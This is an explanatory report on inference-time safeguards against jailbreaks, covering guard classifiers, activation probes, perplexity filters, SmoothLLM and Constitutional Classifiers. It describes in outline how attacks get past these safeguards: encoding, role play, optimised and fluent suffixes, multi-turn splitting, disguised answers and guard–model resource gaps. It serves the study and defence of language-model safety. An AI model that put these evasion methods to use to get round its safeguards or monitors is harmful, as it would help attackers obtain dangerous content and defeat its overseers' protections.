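# Controlling language model outputs at inference time against unseen attack types

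## What the controls are and what makes an attack unseen

Inference-time controls limit what a language model outputs while it is answering a request. "Inference" means running a finished model, as opposed to training one. The controls work alongside safety training, in which a developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run such controls on models in public use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards on its Astra model, lists trained refusals, classifiers that monitor the system from outside, and offline detection of abuse. OpenAI had added classifiers that read the model's internal state with an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

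Developers build these controls mainly because of jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and prompts the model in a way that gets it to produce output its safeguards should prevent, for example by asking for a story whose hero explains the forbidden information. Prompt injection is a related problem in which the user is usually the victim, because the hostile text is in material the model reads, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to the assistant summarising it.

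### One request, followed through the system

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study of why safety training fails, uses a mild request to name the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Suppose the developer has decided that its model should not help with this.

A control can act on the prompt before the model begins to answer, usually through a guard classifier, a separate model that scores text for harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned a language model to block prompts that make harmful requests or try to set up a code in which to hide the answer. A guard classifier that covered vandalism would block the plain stop-sign question at this stage.

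If the prompt passes, the guarded model (the one whose outputs the control is meant to constrain) splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The stop-sign question might score 0.9 and a question about pruning a tree 0.1. A probe needs very little extra computation because the guarded model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use one to screen all traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their work informed the probes Google now runs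 on its Gemini models, although existing designs performed badly when inputs shifted from short prompts to long ones.

Steering changes activations during generation to make some behaviour more or less likely, for instance by adding a pattern associated with refusal when the model receives the stop-sign question.

The model then produces a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. A control can also influence that choice, for example by raising the probability of words that begin a refusal. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this "safety-aware decoding" among the defences that act at the generation stage.

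The last place to apply a control is the answer itself. Users see the answer as it is generated, so a classifier that waited for the end would act too late. The output classifier built by Sharma and colleagues estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the stream when the estimate passes a set level. The code that stops the stream matters as much as the classifier. During red teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one apparent success depended entirely on that error. Cunningham and colleagues later switched to an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it, because an answer written in agreed code words can look innocent by itself.

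A flagged request isn't always refused. In one version of the system by Cunningham and colleagues, a small classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one for a second check. For biology requests to its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic blocks flagged content and sends it to a less capable model. Account bans and offline review happen later and are not inference-time controls, though they affect how long an attacker can keep trying.

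### Thresholds and error rates

Classifiers and probes give scores, and someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the system acts. For example, a detector with a threshold of 0.8 might be tested on 200 harmful exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones. If ten of the harmful exchanges score below 0.8, the miss rate is 5%. If 20 of the harmless ones score above it, the false positive rate is 0.2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch some of the ten missed exchanges but also flag more harmless ones. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff for Fable 5 by deliberately setting its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign, a band it calls the "safety margin".

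The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer from the whole system, so four harmful answers in 100 attempts is a rate of 4%. Anthropic reports that its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers reduced this rate from 86% to 4.4%. A detector's miss rate is different, because the guarded model may still refuse an attack that the detector misses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, estimate the success rate of the whole system by multiplying the attack's success rate on the unprotected model by the detector's miss rate. If an attack jailbreaks the unprotected model 80% of the time and the detector misses 5% of attacks, the attack succeeds 4% of the time. This calculation is correct only if the detector misses successful and unsuccessful attempts equally often, which may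 not be true.

A success rate measured in one test also may not hold in another. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, treat each rate as specific to the combination of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and the judge that decides what counts as harmful. They also found that a rate can be low simply because the model failed to carry out a disguised request. In an earlier test by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. But 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor an answer, because the model could not read the encoding.

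### Why safety training leaves a gap

*Jailbroken* is the origin of the explanation most researchers still start from. Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

One way an attack can succeed is through what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If a user asks the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, the model complies because the instruction looks harmless, and a refusal then becomes a very unlikely continuation. To test this explanation, the researchers kept the attack and changed only the phrase. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of 32 test requests (seven) with the enthusiastic opening and 6% (two) with a plain "Hello!" The sample was small, but a second test supported the same explanation. An attack that forbade the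 usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules.

The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a large, varied body of text and its refusals from a much smaller one, so some of its abilities work in settings that safety training did not cover. Base64 is the standard example. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them, so GPT-4's greater ability had made it vulnerable to a new attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither problem, and that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

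The authors acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. Later papers still build on the idea. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it according to which domains of language each stage of training covered, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for mismatched generalisation. Zhang and colleagues count 18 of 19 earlier detectors as handling attacks that exploit competing objectives, but only ten as handling attacks that exploit mismatched generalisation. They were promoting their own detector, so their count is best read as a rough guide.

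Training has improved a good deal since 2023, but it still doesn't stop every attack. On cyber jailbreak evaluations run by OpenAI, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

Those layers may not fully escape the same two problems. A guard classifier that only scores harm has no competing goal of helpfulness for an attacker to exploit, which should weaken attacks of the first sort. Mismatched generalisation can still occur because the classifier, too, learns from a limited set of examples, and the guarded model may be able to interpret a disguised request of a kind absent from those examples.

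### Three degrees of novelty

People use "unseen attack" for at least three different things, and the differences matter a great deal when someone quotes a test result.

The mildest form of unseen attack is new wording within a known attack type. For example, a developer might train a detector on a thousand role-play prompts and test it on a hundred others with different characters and plots. The next form is a new attack type, a family of attacks whose method is absent from the data used to train or tune the defence. A detector trained on role play might, for instance, be tested on encoded text. This is the most useful sense of "unseen attack", and the one this report uses. The third form is an adaptive attack, which someone develops against a particular defence by observing what it blocks and adjusting the attack.

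Good results on new wordings of a known attack type are weak evidence about new types, because a detector can get them by recognising the attack's format. Wei and colleagues found an example in Claude v1.3, a 2023 Anthropic model that had apparently been trained against harmful role play. A popular role-play attack worked on 75% of the test requests with GPT-4, but it and every other role-play attack in the study failed completely with Claude. Someone who tested only role-play attacks, however many variants they wrote, would have judged the model secure. Yet an attack that combined several other methods, including encoding, got harmful answers from Claude on 84% of the same requests. Claude also refused a harmless request when it was written as role play, which suggests it had learned to refuse the role-play format itself.

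An adaptive attacker also makes things worse, because it needs only one method that works and can keep looking for it, while a test on a fixed set of attacks measures an average. When Wei and colleagues counted a request as lost if any of 28 attacks succeeded on it, Claude's failure rate rose to 100%. They called this "adaptive", though it only means picking from a ready-made list. Zhang and colleagues went further by giving an attacker full access to the guarded model and to HiddenDetect, a detector that reads activations, and optimising prompts against both. The detector then caught almost nothing, and 78% of attempts on one model and 90% on another both evaded it and jailbroke the model.

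Few attackers have that much access to a commercial system, but attackers with none also adapt. Sharma and colleagues reported that their improved classifiers led the system to refuse over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Cunningham and colleagues later tested the same kind of defence, with one classifier on prompts and another on answers, against red-teamers who used only prompts. They found two classes of attack that got past it. One scattered fragments of a harmful request across innocent material, and the other disguised the answer. These attacks were both new in type and adapted to the defence, as serious attacks often are, and the earlier 95% refusal rate did not predict their success.

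### What to settle before building anything

The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to write down what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. The same test results can mean success or failure depending on these choices.

To define which outputs Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should prevent, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It blocks prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and for now it also blocks high-risk work, such as penetration testing, which defenders do every day. It means to allow low-risk work in many cases and benign work in general, but the safety margin blocks some of both. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so even if the model stays the same, an output worth blocking one year may be harmless the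 next, once ordinary scanners detect the same flaw.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) plans for a novice attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Attackers also differ in their access to the model. Most customers of a hosted model have what Hong and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they see only its inputs and outputs. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine has white-box access, which adds the model's parameters, and can run the model without a separate classifier.

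The hardest choice is how to define failure. Sharma and colleagues defined it as a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful requests in a domain. They were worried about non-experts making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, who would need detailed help with many steps from a source reliable enough to follow without checking. One leaked answer does not provide that. Their first system met this standard. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of red teaming, no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Red-teamers did extract some harmful information, so the system would have failed a standard that allowed no leaks.

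The threshold for a successful attack can vary within a single study. Cunningham and colleagues tested their two-stage system with eight questions and counted five "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got the system to answer more than five of the questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give. None got it to answer all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

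Without an agreed criterion for a jailbreak, there is no way to settle disputes over whether one occurred. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots of its answers on sensitive topics, including explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true one would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help.

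The universal standard suits harms that take many steps but fits others poorly. In cybersecurity, a single answer can be enough to cause serious harm if it reveals an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could find it, and how easily they could turn it into a real attack. But reviewers may raise the final rating when one output is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

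## Why a defence tuned on known attacks misses new ones

Developers tune a defence by adjusting it until it separates examples of harmful text from harmless ones. The defence can end up relying on any trait that divides the examples, even one unrelated to harm, and an attack without that trait can get through. The problem is easiest to see in two defences from 2023 that their designers deliberately built around a single trait.

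### Two defences against optimised suffixes

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published GCG, a program that adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model stops refusing. The final string usually looks like gibberish, which is easy to measure.

The usual measure is perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and for a text of n tokens:

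log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token n)]

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in a standard test set, so that only an attack suffix could trigger the filter. On five small open models, the filter missed at most 1% of suffix attacks, and a second version that checked ten tokens at a time missed none. The first filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions and the second flagged 9%, which the researchers considered too many to block outright.

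They then tested an attacker who knew about the filter and optimised suffixes for both fluency and effectiveness. As they gave fluency more weight, the attack soon worked no better than the request with no suffix. Jain and colleagues left open whether a better optimiser would change this, and one appeared the following month. *AutoDAN* (2023) reported suffixes with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. The attack text was more predictable than what people usually type, so a threshold low enough to catch it would have blocked most ordinary prompts too.

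Later tests found the same split between suffix attacks and fluent ones. *LatentBreak* (2025) applied a filter that looks for the most surprising ten-token stretch in a prompt to attacks on 13 models. The success rate of suffix attacks fell to near zero, but an attack that kept its prompts meaningful still succeeded at a substantial rate. The filter also stopped AutoDAN, a name shared by two published attacks. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 jailbreaks written in fluent language and ran them on six open models. Their perplexity detector flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. They count this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records are the same 100 prompts repeated across models and thresholds. Alon and Kamfonas, who developed this kind of filter, had warned that it fails on prompts people write by hand.

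SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on a different trait of the same attack, which is that an optimised suffix works only if nearly all its characters are right. In tests on GCG suffixes, some kinds of random change to 10% of the characters cut the attack success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, randomly changes characters in each copy and has the model answer all of them. A judge then decides whether each answer is harmful, and the system returns an answer that matches the majority verdict.

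The vote matters because a single altered copy may still work. Let α be the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With N copies, the probability of a safe result is:

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the system gives a safe answer 99.4% of the time if α is 0.8 but only 3.3% of the time if α is 0.2, because the vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack fails once k or more characters of its suffix change. If k is larger than the number of characters the defence alters, α is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A role-play story is such an attack, since it still makes sense with typos.

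SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 98% on Vicuna and about 50% on Llama 2, both open models, to below 1% on each. It typically needed 20 or fewer queries per prompt, while the attack took about 256,000 to produce one suffix. Robey and colleagues also optimised suffixes against a version of the defence and found them no stronger than before, but that test covered only suffix attacks. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises fluent prompts. It cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

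Random errors also make ordinary prompts harder to understand. In one configuration, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore replaced the errors with paraphrases and summaries. This helps normal users, but a faithful paraphrase also preserves an attack written in fluent language.

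Pratap and colleagues found that their 100 fluent jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with paraphrasing, averaged across six models. Four of the models refused every prompt even with no defence, so these averages mostly reflect the other two. On one of them, Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. That increase may be real, but it is one of 30 comparisons, with no correction for multiple comparisons, and an automated judge scored the answers. The results are stronger evidence that SmoothLLM doesn't help against fluent attacks than that it makes those attacks more successful.

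Both defences can still be useful against the attack they were built for. Jain and colleagues suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to further checks instead of discarding them.

### Shortcuts in trained detectors

A trained detector learns which traits to look for from its training data, so its developers may not know which ones it uses. It can rely on a feature that correlates with harm in that data but does not make a text harmful, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

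Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful prompts, of which 900 use role play, and 1,000 harmless ones, of which ten do. A detector that flags all role play and nothing else would catch 90% of the harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 1%. It would score well on a test drawn from the same collection but catch no encoded attacks. Adding 10,000 more harmful role-play prompts would only strengthen this shortcut. The developer would need examples that break the link between role play and harm, such as harmless role play and harmful requests in other forms. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role play may have come from a similar shortcut.

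*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) documents a shortcut in guard classifiers that judge answers. In the training datasets it examined, answers with refusal wording almost always had the label "unharmful". The label is usually right, but an answer can contain both a refusal and harmful material. In tests, nine guards from six families treated the wording itself as a sign of safety. The effect was stronger when the wording expressed a refusal more completely, and it did not depend on where in the answer the wording appeared.

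The researchers could also suppress the shortcut inside the guards while broadly preserving their normal accuracy. They developed the correction using refusals at the start of answers, but it also worked at other positions and on other datasets. This suggests that the guards had often detected the harm but the refusal wording outweighed it. The result is encouraging, but someone had to suspect this shortcut before they could remove it. Probes can rely on surface features in the same way.

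### What the training data leave out

Even without shortcuts, a detector is trained on only a small part of what attackers can write. Hong and colleagues assembled 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, a very large collection for the field, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. A detector can generalise, so it doesn't need to be trained on every string. The more serious problem is that the collection contains only attacks that people have already found and recorded, so it isn't a random sample of possible attacks.

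Attackers can also combine methods. Hong and colleagues sort black-box attacks into 16 subcategories and let one attack belong to several. Sixteen methods make 120 possible pairs, and each new method adds more. Some researchers think new attacks mostly recombine old skills, which would make them easier to prepare for. But restyling harmful requests as verse, an apparently superficial change, has defeated safeguards on many models.

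A defence that stops single-prompt attacks can still miss attacks spread over a conversation. In tests by Pratap and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 jailbreaks that came as a single prompt. When the attack was spread over four turns, each harmless by itself, it succeeded in 75.7% of 1,000 conversations. A monitor read the whole conversation after every turn, but it flagged only 12% of successful jailbreaks across the six models tested. Its original developers had reported a 93% defence success rate on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues attribute the difference to their attacks, whose individual steps looked less suspicious than those in the benchmark. They also added their own rule for when to stop a conversation, so the two figures describe slightly different defences.

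*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five lightweight defences on small open models. The defences reduced simple attacks, but long prompts with many reasoning steps consistently got past them.

Guard classifiers also lose accuracy on new data, and learning theory offers a way to describe how much they could lose. In work published in 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for a classifier that learns from one set of data and then meets another:

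error on new data ≤ error on old data + distance + irreducible error

Two classifiers of the same kind may disagree at different rates on the old data and the new data. The distance is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of such classifiers. The irreducible error is the lowest total error that a single classifier of that kind could make on the two datasets. It is large when no single classifier of that kind does well on both.

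If a detector has a 2% error on old attacks, the distance between the old and new data is 30%, and the irreducible error is 5%, its error on the new data can be at most 37%. This is only an upper bound, so the actual error might be 3%. If the three terms add up to more than 100%, the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

The bound is also hard to use in advance. Estimating the distance requires a sample of the new data, and estimating the irreducible error requires labels for that sample, but a developer has neither for an attack type nobody has seen. Better training on old attacks reduces only the first term. The bound covers total error, so if attacks make up 1% of traffic, a detector that flags nothing has an error of only 1%. A low bound therefore doesn't guarantee a low miss rate, least of all against an attacker who can choose the new data.

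### Text the guard cannot read

Some new attacks get through because they use an encoding, such as Base64, that the main model can read and a weaker guard cannot. Developers usually give a guard much less computing power than the main model because it has to check a great deal of traffic without slowing down the service. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) calls this "resource asymmetry" and points out that if a guard were as capable as the main model, a developer could use the guard as the main model.

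When a guard lets an encoded attack through, it may have failed to decode the text, or it may have recovered the harmful content and still returned "safe". *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tries to separate these cases by training a probe to recognise harmful content in the guard's activations on plain text, then comparing the probe's reading with the guard's verdict on an encoded prompt. If the probe finds the content and the guard still returns "safe", the failure is in the decision, and more training on verdicts might fix it. If the guard never recovered the content, that training won't help, because the guard's activations contain nothing on which to base a better decision.

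The difference affects how to repair a guard, but the test cannot always show which case applies. The two guards each blocked at most 2% of prompts written in ciphers, and the researchers could not establish that either had decoded anything. A probe trained on plain text might also miss content that the guard represents differently.

Researchers found almost no clear cases in which a guard blocked encoded text it had not decoded, so these guards do not seem to have learned to treat strange-looking text as suspicious. A developer could add a rule that blocks everything the guard cannot decode. This would stop some attacks, but it would also block programmers who paste in harmless encoded data.

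### Attackers choose the weak spot

The gaps above would matter less if attackers picked their methods at random. Consider a detector tested on three attack types:

| Attack type | Share of test set | Miss rate | Contribution to average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role play | 60% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Optimised suffixes | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |
| Encoding | 10% | 60% | 6.0 points |
| **All attacks** | **100%** | | **7.2%** |

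The detector misses 7.2% of attacks on average, but it misses 60% of attacks that use encoding. If each encoded attempt had an independent 60% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who tried three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one past it.

The average also depends heavily on which attack types the developer included. Without the encoded prompts, the detector's average miss rate would be 1.3%. If the developer eliminated every miss on role play, the average over all three types would fall from 7.2% to 6.6%, but the detector would miss just as many encoded prompts as before.

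Attackers don't need much insight to find a type of attack that the defence misses. Hong and colleagues describe attacks that use genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning or other language models to revise prompts according to what worked before. People also share prompts that succeed. Pratap and colleagues drew their prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. People tend to drop attacks that fail and copy those that work, so the attacks in use shift towards the types the defence misses.

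Developers should therefore report the miss rate for each attack type as well as the average, and test enough examples of each type. If the test set above had only 100 prompts, the 60% miss rate would come from six misses in ten prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%.

### Limits on what any filter can guarantee

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two arguments that a filter judging the meaning of text cannot be perfect.

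The first argument uses Rice's theorem, according to which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls within a given acceptable set. A filter that must judge code by its behaviour faces this problem. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. Antivirus software faces the same difficulty and is still useful.

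Their second argument does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it when the filter does not, and that a harmful text remains harmful after transformation. Any innocent-looking answer could then be a transformed harmful one. A filter that strictly applies these assumptions must allow everything or block everything.

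The proof makes demanding assumptions. It needs the model to transform text accurately, and models make mistakes at this, though access to a code interpreter helps. It also allows a transformation tailored to a particular answer, in which case much of the harmful information may be in the user's key rather than the model's output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually cannot tailor it this way and would use general methods such as encryption. The result covers output filters, but an exchange classifier might detect a user's request for a disguised answer. The researchers argue, however, that judging complicated instructions in a prompt leads back to the first problem. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

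*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the gap in computing power between guard and model. Its main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve, even with many machines working at once. In the standard version, the solver must square a number repeatedly, with each step depending on the one before, while the maker knows a secret that allows a shortcut.

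If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, one can construct a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The harmful request is in effect locked inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a weaker assumption is enough to show that even much more powerful filters fail.

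This proves that some models have no efficient prompt filter, but not that any model now in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* describes attacks on deployed systems that exploit the gap the proof depends on. The theorem is best read as a warning against promising that a small external filter will catch every attack. It does not rule out a filter that stops nearly all attacks by ordinary users. Nor does it rule out an effective probe, because a probe reads activations the guarded model has already computed, but it does not guarantee that a probe will work.

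Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. The proof requires that the harm in an answer be hard to detect, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that easy case, at least for a filter with enough expertise to understand them.

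## Building a classifier that blocks harmful exchanges

The information an attacker wants changes more slowly than the methods used to get it. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs roughly the same facts whether they ask in plain English, in a cipher or through a story. A guard classifier trained to recognise those facts is therefore more likely to catch a new attack than one trained to recognise ciphers and stories.

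In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to resist attacks that had already succeeded, but the resistance did not reliably carry over, for example from text to code. They then developed Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate from the model and trained largely on examples generated from a written description of harm.

### Writing the rules

The first step is to write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes what to block and what to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most dangerous chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and includes everyday chemistry, such as cooking and cleaning products, and unrelated topics, such as workout plans. It also includes harmful topics outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier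 is only meant to catch chemical weapons content and other safeguards have to deal with the rest.

The harmless rules reduce false alarms and also help catch attacks. Suppose a poorly trained classifier gives questions about kitchen chemistry a score of 0.7. The developer has to set the threshold above 0.7 to avoid blocking cooks, so a disguised attack that scores 0.6 gets through. If better training lowers the score for kitchen questions to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the same attack. Sharma and colleagues found that adding data generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers were already trained on a fixed pool of harmless text. Removing any one of the harmless groups also made the classifiers worse.

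### Generating and widening the examples

A "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, then writes prompts that cover every category in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any refusals, since labelling them as harmful answers would teach the classifier to flag refusals. At this stage, the data contain no attack methods.

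The next step is to transform these examples while preserving their meaning, using methods such as translation, paraphrase, changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and known jailbreak techniques. The pipeline also combines these transformations. Ten transformations make 90 ordered pairs, so 1,000 prompts could become 90,000 doubly transformed ones.

Translation and paraphrase teach the classifier that the same content can take many forms, so they still train it mainly to recognize harm. The jailbreak techniques train it to recognize known attacks, which risks the role-play shortcut described earlier. Sharma and colleagues also transformed harmless examples, which should have reduced that risk.

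Automated red teaming stays closest to known attacks. The helpful-only model receives descriptions of existing jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks based on them, including long and multi-turn ones. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and they recommend keeping only those that get harmful answers from a helpful-only model.

Adding machine-generated attacks helped the classifiers in the researchers' first system, but they left this step out of the second because the supposedly harmless examples it produced were too similar to the harmful categories, which made the labels unreliable. Their best-known automated result comes from the second system, so it doesn't depend on machine-generated attacks.

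The developers also add ordinary harmless prompts, which Anthropic collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations. They train the prompt classifier to block any attempt to set up a code, whatever its purpose, and instruct it to flag conversations it cannot understand at all. This covers ciphers that haven't been invented yet, but it will also block some people who use codes only for puzzles.

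### Training the classifiers

The prompt classifier is a language model fine-tuned to finish a sentence stating whether a conversation is harmful. The answer classifier has to score the answer at every token, so Sharma and colleagues added a small layer that turns the model's internal state into a number. The sentence-completion method was more accurate for both classifiers, but the added layer made it easier to check an answer while the user was reading it.

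The classifier started as a model with no safety training. A model that has already learned to refuse has also learned a definition of harm, which may cover every discussion of explosives, and this interferes with learning a narrower one.

To train the answer classifier, they minimised this loss for an answer of T tokens:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pₜ is the probability of harm the classifier gives after reading t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The first term continues training the model on ordinary text prediction, and λ sets the weight of that term.

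Every prefix gets the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict whether the full answer will be harmful. This also saves labelling work. By contrast, *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that SCM, another guard that checks answers as they appear, was trained on fine-grained labels within each text. StreamGuard, the model in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), also forecasts harm, while the paper's comparison system is meant to detect when an answer becomes unsafe.

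When harmful and harmless answers begin the same way, a classifier trained to forecast harm learns to score their shared opening as partly harmful, even though the opening itself is innocent. If half the answers with that opening turn out to be harmful, the loss is lowest when the classifier scores it at 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss for their probe partly for this reason.

There are two ways to calculate pₜ. Per-token scoring uses the classifier's score at the current token. Cumulative-maximum scoring uses the highest score so far, which is closer to how the system works in practice, because it cannot undo a decision to stop an answer. Consider a four-token answer:

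| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-token score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the answer is harmless, the cross-entropy adds up to 3.7 with per-token scoring and 5.1 with the cumulative maximum. The larger penalty makes sense because the spike at token 3 would have cut off a harmless answer. If the answer is harmful, the total is 4.1 with per-token scoring and 3.7 with the cumulative maximum. The drop at token 4 no longer raises the total, since the system would already have stopped the answer.

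Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable. At each position, only the highest-scoring token so far receives a correction, so the classifier learns little from the others. They therefore blended the two methods:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. When ω is 0.5, the fourth token in the example gets a score of 0.75. Training therefore starts by correcting the classifier at every token and ends with the scoring that matches its actual use.

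A classifier can recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. To check for this, the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. When only the answer classifier had blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the classifier would have stopped it. Another language model judged the visible part already harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of the attempts.

### What the automated test held out

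In an automated test on ten questions about chemical weapons, the guarded system refused over 95% of held-out attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues disguised the questions by combining jailbreak techniques from published work and their own red teaming with transformations such as ciphers and translation. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards.

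The held-out part contained 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the classifiers' training data. Some were entirely new, and the researchers had designed others to get past classifiers. Only the methods of disguise were new, though. All the attempts concerned the same ten questions, in a domain the constitution described in detail. That is an average of 568 attempts per question, so the sample is much less varied than its size suggests.

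The researchers also separated the data by individual technique rather than by attack type, so a cipher absent from training could still resemble one the classifier had learned from. The result is stronger evidence about new attacks than a test on new wordings of old ones would give, but weaker than a test that held out a whole family of attacks, such as every cipher.

They picked the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false positives within set limits. Their description doesn't rule out that this dataset included the held-out attempts. If it did, they tuned the thresholds on those attempts, even though the attempts were new to the classifiers, and the 95% figure may be somewhat optimistic.

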